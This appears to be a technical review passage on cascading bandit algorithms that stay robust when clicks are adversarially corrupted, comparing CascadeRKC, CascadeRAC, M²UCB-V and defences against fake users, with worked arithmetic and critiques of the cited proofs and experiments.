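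Kaluguri and Karamchandani show that random errors leave the ranking of items intact if the rates of deleted clicks and false clicks are the same for every item and add up to less than 1. Suppose a fault deletes 10 per cent of clicks and turns 5 per cent of rejections into clicks. An item with attraction 0.5 then appears to have 0.475, and one with 0.2 appears to have 0.22 (own arithmetic). The learner needs more data to separate them but still ranks them correctly without any defence, so an adversary has to be selective to do lasting harm.

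### Fast and slow layers

Lykouris and colleagues start from active arm elimination, an algorithm for ordinary bandits that tries all arms in turn and permanently drops an arm once its upper confidence bound falls below another arm's lower bound. An adversary can make it drop the best arm by corrupting on the order of log T rounds at the start.

A learner that knows C can prevent this by widening each arm's margin to

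$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(2LT/\delta)}{n(a)}} + \frac{C}{n(a)},$$

where L is the number of arms and δ is the failure probability it accepts. C false reports can move an average of n observations by at most C/n, so the second term covers the worst that the adversary can do. But the learner then keeps poor arms much longer, even if nobody attacks.

To avoid that loss on uncorrupted data, Lykouris and colleagues run two copies of the algorithm. The fast copy uses ordinary margins and chooses the arm in most rounds. The slow copy chooses with probability 1/C in each round, so on average it receives about one of the C false reports, and a slightly wider margin is enough to protect it. When the slow copy drops an arm, the fast copy drops it too. If the fast copy has no arms left, the learner plays one that the slow copy still has.

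When C is unknown, the learner runs about log₂ T copies, or layers, and chooses layer ℓ with probability 2^−ℓ. Any layer that acts less often than once in C rounds receives almost no corruption. It eventually drops the poor arms, and every faster layer has to drop them as well. With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret is at most of order

$$\sum_{a \ne a^*} \frac{L\,C\log(LT/\delta) + \log T}{\Delta_a}\,\log(LT/\delta).$$

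The correction can take a long time. Suppose two arms differ by 0.2, the run lasts ten million rounds and C is 1,000. With δ at 1 per cent, layer 10 needs about 3,100 trials of each arm to separate them, and because it acts only once in 1,024 rounds, this takes more than six million rounds. If the false reports have made all the faster layers favour the worse arm, the service could lose over a million clicks by then (own arithmetic). The loss is proportional to C, but each false report may lose the service more than a thousand clicks.

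### Methods that assume nothing about the clicks

Another approach drops the assumption that items have fixed attraction probabilities. EXP3, the standard algorithm of this kind for ordinary bandits, selects every arm with some probability and adjusts the probabilities as rewards arrive. Its guarantee holds for any sequence of rewards, so a burst of false rewards early on can't permanently skew its selections.

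On honest data, an adversarial algorithm has higher regret than CascadeUCB1. An arm that has done badly so far might do well later, so the algorithm cannot rule it out as quickly as CascadeUCB1 does, and its regret is of order √T. Over a million rounds, √T is 1,000, while the natural logarithm of T is about 14. *Cascading Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions* makes this criticism of the ranked bandit, the older method that runs a separate bandit at each position. The ranked bandit can use an adversarial algorithm at every position, but then it has √T regret even if all the clicks are honest.

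Some adversarial algorithms also do well on uncorrupted data. *Online Learning to Rank under Corruption* tested one of these, called FTRL, which quickly found the best list when there was no corruption. When more than 5 per cent of rounds were corrupted, it did worse than every other algorithm tested on all three datasets. This may be partly because its guarantee covers rewards that add up across the items in a list, and clicks in a cascade do not add up this way.

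### CascadeRKC and CascadeRAC

*Cascading Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions*, published in February 2025, adapts the layered method to lists. CascadeRKC needs to know C, and CascadeRAC doesn't.

Both use ordinary click averages and a procedure called position-based elimination. The learner tracks dropped items separately for each position, and it drops an item from position k once k other items have lower confidence bounds above that item's upper bound. Eventually, only the best item remains eligible for the top position, only the best two for the second, and so on. A single rule for the whole list would be more lenient, because it could drop an item only after finding K better ones.

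In each round, CascadeRKC takes these steps:

1. Choose the slow copy with probability 1/C and otherwise the fast copy.
2. Fill the list from the top, choosing for each position the least examined item that the copy still allows there.
3. Show the list, receive the reported click and update the chosen copy's averages for the items that count as examined.
4. Drop items that fail the test. If the slow copy drops an item from a position, drop it there in the fast copy too.

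The margins are

$$\text{fast: } \sqrt{\frac{\log(8LT/\delta)}{n(e)}}, \qquad \text{slow: } \sqrt{\frac{\log(8LT/\delta)}{n(e)}} + \frac{2\log(8LT/\delta)}{n(e)}.$$

CascadeRAC replaces the two copies with about log T layers, as in the original method. With Δₑ again the gap between item e and the weakest of the K best items, the regret bounds are of order

$$\text{CascadeRKC: } \sum_{e=K+1}^{L} \frac{K L C \log^2(LT/\delta)}{\Delta_e},$$

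$$\text{CascadeRAC: } \sum_{e=K+1}^{L} \frac{K\bigl(LC\log(LT/\delta) + \log T\bigr)\log(LT/\delta)}{\Delta_e}.$$

*Online Learning to Rank under Corruption* points out that, without corruption, CascadeRAC's bound still exceeds the best possible rate by a factor of K and an extra logarithm. With lists of one item, both bounds match those of Lykouris and colleagues.

#### The tests

The main test used 500 synthetic items with attraction probabilities between 0 and 0.5, lists of five items, and a million rounds. The adversary, whose target was the least attractive item, could erase any click on another item. The "periodic" attack ran for the first 10,000 of every 100,000 rounds, and the "early" attack ran only for the first 100,000 rounds. The MovieLens test used 500 films and two million rounds. The table gives the clicks lost, averaged over ten runs. The paper prints the last figure for CascadeKL-UCB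 as "18,6502", presumably with a misplaced comma.

| Test | CascadeRKC | CascadeRAC | CascadeUCB1 | CascadeUCB-V | CascadeKL-UCB | Ranked bandit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, periodic | 2,499 | 4,930 | 23,290 | 27,311 | 29,371 | 31,318 |
| Synthetic, early | 68,876 | 72,468 | 134,457 | 89,612 | 97,822 | 81,415 |
| MovieLens, periodic | 4,246 | 51,246 | 208,507 | 403,174 | 79,645 | 89,039 |
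| MovieLens, early | 24,327 | 66,342 | 114,811 | 314,875 | 186,502 | 92,246 |

The new algorithms lost the fewest clicks in every row and also did best on data from Yelp and the search engine Yandex. The slow copy can hardly explain these results, because it acts with probability 1/C. With roughly 100,000 corrupted rounds, that is about ten times in a million rounds, too few to try each of 500 items even once (by this report's arithmetic). CascadeRKC was in effect running only its fast copy, which has no special protection.

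The paper's explanation for the periodic results is more convincing. Once the learner has dropped the poor items, later bursts of false reports can't bring them back. This works only if the learner drops the right items first, and attacks on BatchRank and TopRank succeeded before that point. The early attack made CascadeRKC's loss on the synthetic data 28 times as large. A list of five random items would lose about 0.2 clicks per round, so 68,876 lost clicks correspond to about 336,000 rounds of random lists, more than three times the length of the attack (own arithmetic).

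The attack was also weaker than those proven to succeed against CascadeUCB1. The least attractive of 500 such items has an attraction probability of about 0.001, so the target got almost no clicks either, and the adversary mostly made all the items look equally bad. The attack also had no companion items to fill the rest of the list.

The experiments presumably used narrower margins than the published ones, and the theorem doesn't apply to narrower margins. With the published margins, the fast copy couldn't drop even the worst item until users had examined every item about 350 times. By then it would have lost roughly 10,000 clicks, four times the total reported under the periodic attack (own arithmetic).

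### M²UCB-V and the median of clicks

*Online Learning to Rank under Corruption*, from November 2025, aims to remove both the extra cost on honest data and the multiplication of C by 1/Δ. It first describes MUCB-V, which needs to know C:

1. Show each item until it has at least 10C observations.
2. Divide each item's observations at random into blocks, take the median of each block and average the medians.
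3. Convert this average into an estimate ŵ(e) of the item's attraction probability.
4. Add a margin that is narrower for items with very low or very high click rates:

$$A\sqrt{\frac{\hat w(e)\,(1-\hat w(e))\log t}{n(e)}} + B\,\frac{\log t}{n(e)},$$

where A and B are constants.

5. Show the K items with the highest totals and record the feedback. Then repeat from step 2.

M²UCB-V runs copies of this algorithm for C = 0, 1, 2, 4 and so on, compares their performance and discards those that are clearly worse, so it doesn't need to know C. Its stated regret is of order

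$$LC + \frac{L\log T}{\Delta},$$

where Δ is the smallest gap between a poor item and a good one. If this holds, the algorithm matches the best possible rate on honest clicks, and each false report costs at most a multiple of L clicks, however small the gaps are.

#### Medians of zeros and ones

A median protects against extreme values. If four measurements are near 10 and the fifth is a million, their average is useless but their median is still about 10. Clicks have no extreme values. The median of a block of zeros and ones is simply a majority vote, 1 if more than half the observations are clicks and 0 if not. For an item with attraction probability w and a block of odd size b, the chance of a 1 is

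$$q_b(w) = \sum_{r=(b+1)/2}^{b}\binom{b}{r}w^r(1-w)^{b-r}.$$

This is far below w for most items, so the algorithm needs step 3, which finds the w for which q_b(w) equals the average of the medians. The proof requires blocks of more than 15 log n observations, or about 105 for an item with 1,000 observations. The table shows how often a block has a majority of clicks for each item in the four-item example (own arithmetic).

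| Item | Attraction | Blocks of 5 | Blocks of 105 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.019 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.16 | 0.000009 |
| D | 0.2 | 0.058 | 0.000000000003 |

A thousand observations make about nine blocks of 105. B will probably have nine zeros, and C and D almost certainly will, so all three get the same estimate, although their ordinary averages would be near 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. More data doesn't solve the problem, because the blocks grow with the data. For any item with an attraction below about 0.32, the expected number of blocks with a majority of clicks shrinks toward zero as observations accumulate (own arithmetic), and most items in a real catalogue have click rates well below that. The proof obscures this problem by treating the quantities A and B as constants, although they depend on the block size.

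The vote also does not filter out false reports, because an erased click looks exactly like a real rejection. The algorithm divides the observations at random, so its estimate depends only on the number of clicks, the number of examinations and how the observations happen to be divided. The estimate therefore contains no information that the plain average lacks, and the first premise of the argument for why these learners are vulnerable still holds.

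In click data, a minority of false reports can change a block's median, although the proof assumes they can't. In a block of five reports with three clicks, erasing one click changes the median from 1 to 0.

The theorem therefore looks too strong even when the learner knows C. Suppose the list has one place, C is 1,000, and there are two items, A with an attraction probability of 0.5 and B with 0.45. MUCB-V first collects 10,000 observations of each item. The adversary erases 1,000 of A's roughly 5,000 clicks, which lowers A's recorded click rate to about 0.4. With a standard variance-aware margin, A's upper bound stays below 0.45 until about round 10¹⁴. Over a billion rounds, the learner loses about 50 million clicks, while the two terms of the regret bound add up to about 2,400 (own arithmetic). Wider margins only increase the number of clicks the adversary has to erase.

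#### The reported improvements

The experiments used 529 restaurants from a Yelp search for pizza in Philadelphia, 500 MovieLens films and 500 artists from the music site LastFM. Each list had ten items, and each run lasted 40,000 rounds. Click probabilities came from average user ratings. The adversary inverted all observed feedback from the start of the run, for up to 25 per cent of the rounds. To justify this level of corruption, the paper cites estimates that about 16 per cent of Yelp reviews and 10 per cent of Amazon ratings are fake, though these figures are for reviews, not clicks.

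M²UCB-V had 97.35 per cent less regret than CascadeUCB-V and 91.60 per cent less than CascadeRAC. The comparison with CascadeRAC is more informative because CascadeUCB-V has no defence against corruption. The paper calls these results "representative" but does not identify the dataset or corruption level. CascadeRAC was the worst algorithm when clicks were uncorrupted, but it did slightly better than M²UCB-V on LastFM when at least 20 per cent of rounds were corrupted.

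The paper also adapted an earlier robust algorithm to the cascade, under the name CascadeCBARBAR. Its regret bound is of order

$$KC + \frac{K^2L\log^2 T}{\Delta},$$

so it multiplies C by the length of the list instead of the size of the catalogue. It updates its choices only at the end of long epochs, however, and M²UCB-V had 98.41 per cent less regret.

The theory can't explain these large differences. At 5 per cent corruption C is 2,000, and a copy of MUCB-V tuned to that level would need ten million rounds for step 1 alone. Even a copy tuned to C = 8 would need all 40,000 rounds for that step (own arithmetic). The good results must have come from copies tuned to almost no corruption, or from a program that differs from the published procedure. It is also unclear how well the results would hold against an adversary who erases only selected clicks. Neither of the two cascade papers tested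 its algorithms against the click-erasing attack of Zuo and colleagues or the blind attack of Chattopadhyay and colleagues.

### Why the attack theorems still hold

Liu and Shroff's attack on every learner with logarithmic regret is consistent with the guarantee of Lykouris and colleagues, because the two adversaries act at different times and the papers count different changes as corruption.

In the four-item example, an adversary who sees each list and erases clicks on A and B needs about 389 changes in 100,000 rounds. An adversary who must act before a randomized learner chooses doesn't know which rounds will show A or B, so it has to suppress both whenever either would have attracted the user. That is 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 70 per cent of rounds, or about 70,000 times. A guarantee that the loss is at most a multiple of 70,000 doesn't rule out the attack, because showing C and D in every round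 loses only 26,000 clicks (own arithmetic).

Even an adversary who acts first can mislead CascadeUCB1 with 389 changes, because the algorithm's lists are predictable. The layered algorithms are harder to mislead because they choose their layer at random.

This protection works only if the adversary commits to a change before the learner draws the layer. Jun and colleagues noted in 2018 that the attacker in the robust setting has to prepare attacks for all arms in advance. The cascade papers are less clear about when the adversary must commit.

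| Work | When the adversary decides | Changes counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lykouris and colleagues | Before the learner draws an arm | Largest change to any arm | Loss proportional to C |
| *Cascading Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions* | After seeing the list, but the proof needs a decision before the draw | Largest change in the displayed list | Loss proportional to C |
| *Online Learning to Rank under Corruption* | After seeing the list, but the proof assumes a fixed plan | Largest change in the displayed list | Loss proportional to C (doubtful) |
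| Zuo and colleagues | After seeing the list and the click | Changed entries in the feedback | About log T changes defeat CascadeUCB1 |

The proof for CascadeRKC multiplies the adversary's changes by 1/C to find how many reach the slow copy. This is correct only if the adversary can't tell which copy is acting. But apart from ties, each copy's past data determines its list, so an adversary who knows the data can compute both lists and see which one appeared. They could then send false reports only when the slow copy is acting. With four items, 100,000 rounds and δ at 1 per cent, the slow copy's extra margin covers about 39 false reports (own arithmetic). If more than that make the slow copy drop a good item, the fast copy has to drop it too.

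Read literally, the guarantees of CascadeRAC and M²UCB-V would contradict a known impossibility result. In their 2024 paper on ordinary bandits under attack, Wang and colleagues state that if an algorithm has regret R on honest data, an adversary who acts after seeing its choice needs only about R changes to force linear regret. The result also applies to cascading bandits, because a cascading bandit with one place in its list is an ordinary bandit. Against this adversary, an algorithm that doesn't know the amount of corruption, C, therefore can't have a regret bound made up of a power of log T and a power of C. Both guarantees have this form, so at best they hold against an adversary who decides before the algorithm draws its choice.

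Which adversary is more realistic depends on who falsifies the clicks. *Robust Thompson Sampling Algorithms Against Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2024) argues for the stronger adversary, because a malicious user sees the recommendation before responding. But a click farm pays for each visit before it knows which layer will produce the list. If layer 10 acts once in 1,024 rounds, only about one in 1,024 fake visits reaches it, whatever the fake user does after seeing the page. Randomized layers can therefore protect against a click farm, but not against someone who can inspect all the traffic and alter only the useful reports, as the click-erasing attacks require.

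### What resistance to the stronger adversary costs

Wang and colleagues also give algorithms for an adversary who sees the chosen arm and its reward. When C is known, they use the margin with the added C/n described earlier, and prove regret of order

$$\sum_{a\ne a^*}\frac{\log T}{\Delta_a} + LC.$$

The second term doesn't include the gap, Δ. Suppose the learner prepares for 389 false reports. Ignoring ordinary uncertainty, it can drop an arm that is worse by Δ only once 2 × 389/n is smaller than Δ, where n is the number of times it has tried the arm. This takes 778/Δ trials. Each trial loses Δ clicks on average, so the learner loses 778 clicks on the arm whatever the gap is, even if no attack occurs (own arithmetic).

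Wang and colleagues prove a lower bound of order LC on the extra loss, so no algorithm can do fundamentally better. Against the weaker adversary, the best possible extra loss is of order C. An adversary that sees the choice first can therefore cause up to L times as much extra loss with the same number of changes.

When the learner doesn't know C, it must give up some performance on honest data to resist corruption. If its regret bound has the form T^α + C^β, where α is at least 1/2 and less than 1, then β must be at least 1/α. An algorithm with √T regret on honest data therefore cannot guarantee an extra loss below order C². Wang and colleagues achieve this order with regret of √(LT) + LC², up to logarithmic factors. More exploration would raise regret on honest data to order T^(3/4) but lower the smallest possible exponent on C from 2 to 4/3.

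Over a million rounds, √T is 1,000 and T^(3/4) is about 31,600 (own arithmetic). A service that wants to withstand thousands of well-chosen changes without knowing their number must accept possibly losing tens of thousands of clicks to exploration, even without an attack. *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* studies the same stronger adversary for arms described by features, again with known and unknown C.

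These lower bounds are for ordinary bandits. Both cascade papers say the best possible rate for cascading bandits under corruption is unknown. It must be at least of order C, since the ordinary bandit is a special case, but nobody has shown how it depends on list length.

### Defences against fake users

Golrezaei and colleagues study a platform that displays its whole catalogue and learns only the order. Real customers follow the cascade model, except that they may leave after any rejection. About log² T fake users are enough to give UCB-type ranking algorithms linear regret.

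In one example, a platform ranks two products, and real customers look only at the top one. Fake users who arrive early can make the better product look worse, so the platform puts the other first. Real customers then never see the better product, so no honest feedback corrects the mistake.

The platform can't drop products in this setting, so the algorithms learn which of two products belongs above the other. They record each settled pair as an arrow in a graph and apply it immediately, even if the rest of the order is still uncertain.

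FAR (Fake-Aware Ranking) takes the number of fake users, F, as an input and widens its margins in proportion to it. Its regret is of order log T + F. FORC (Fake-Oblivious Ranking with Cross-Learning) doesn't need F and uses random layers like those of Lykouris and colleagues. In a cascade, the platform can't control which of the lower products it gets feedback on, so a slow layer could take an extremely long time to learn about them. FORC shortens this time by sharing some of the faster layers' feedback with slower ones. It also copies every arrow that a slow layer establishes to the faster layers.

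FORC's regret is of order F log T, leaving out factors that depend on the number of products and the gaps between them. *Online Learning to Rank under Corruption* gives the full bound, which multiplies F by the square of the number of products and sums over all pairs of products. In simulations with synthetic data, FORC still did better than FAR, even though FAR was given the number of fake users. FAR's margins have to allow for the worst that F fake users could do, so the margins stay wide even when those users do much less.

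### Sellers who can only add clicks

Defence is much easier if nobody can lower a rival's reported rewards. In *Combinatorial Bandits under Strategic Manipulations*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2021) let only arms outside the best combination raise their own reported rewards, each up to a fixed budget, as a seller might by buying clicks. No arm can change another's reports.

Suppose the seller of item C, with attraction 0.3, buys 389 false clicks to compete with item B, with attraction 0.4. After n examinations, C's recorded click rate is about 0.3 + 389/n, which falls below 0.4 once n exceeds 3,890. Until then, the service loses at most 0.1 of a click each time a user examines C, so it loses at most 389 clicks in total. That is at most one lost click per false click, compared with about 67 per erased click in the earlier attack. These figures are this report's own arithmetic and ignore the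 learner's margins.

Ordinary UCB already has this kind of resistance, as *The Intrinsic Robustness of Stochastic Bandits to Strategic Manipulation* (2019) proves for learners that choose one arm per round. To keep an inflated average the seller has to keep paying, because every showing adds honest data. Dong and colleagues extend the result to combinations of arms with an algorithm called SCUCB. It knows the largest budget B of any arm and uses the bound

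$$\hat\mu(a) + \sqrt{\frac{3\log t}{2n(a)}} + \frac{B}{n(a)}.$$

For m arms, the regret is of order m log T + mB if the gaps are fixed. Dong and colleagues tested the algorithm on choosing crowd workers, finding influential people in a network and recommending items online. The algorithm observes the reward of every arm it selects, so the proof doesn't directly cover a cascade, in which the learner gets no feedback on items below a click.

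In a cascade, a false click on the third item also records a rejection of the two items above it, so a seller who can only add clicks to their own product still lowers other sellers' records. Lykouris and colleagues describe bots that search for a competitor's advertisement and then ignore it, which lowers the competitor's record without any false clicks.
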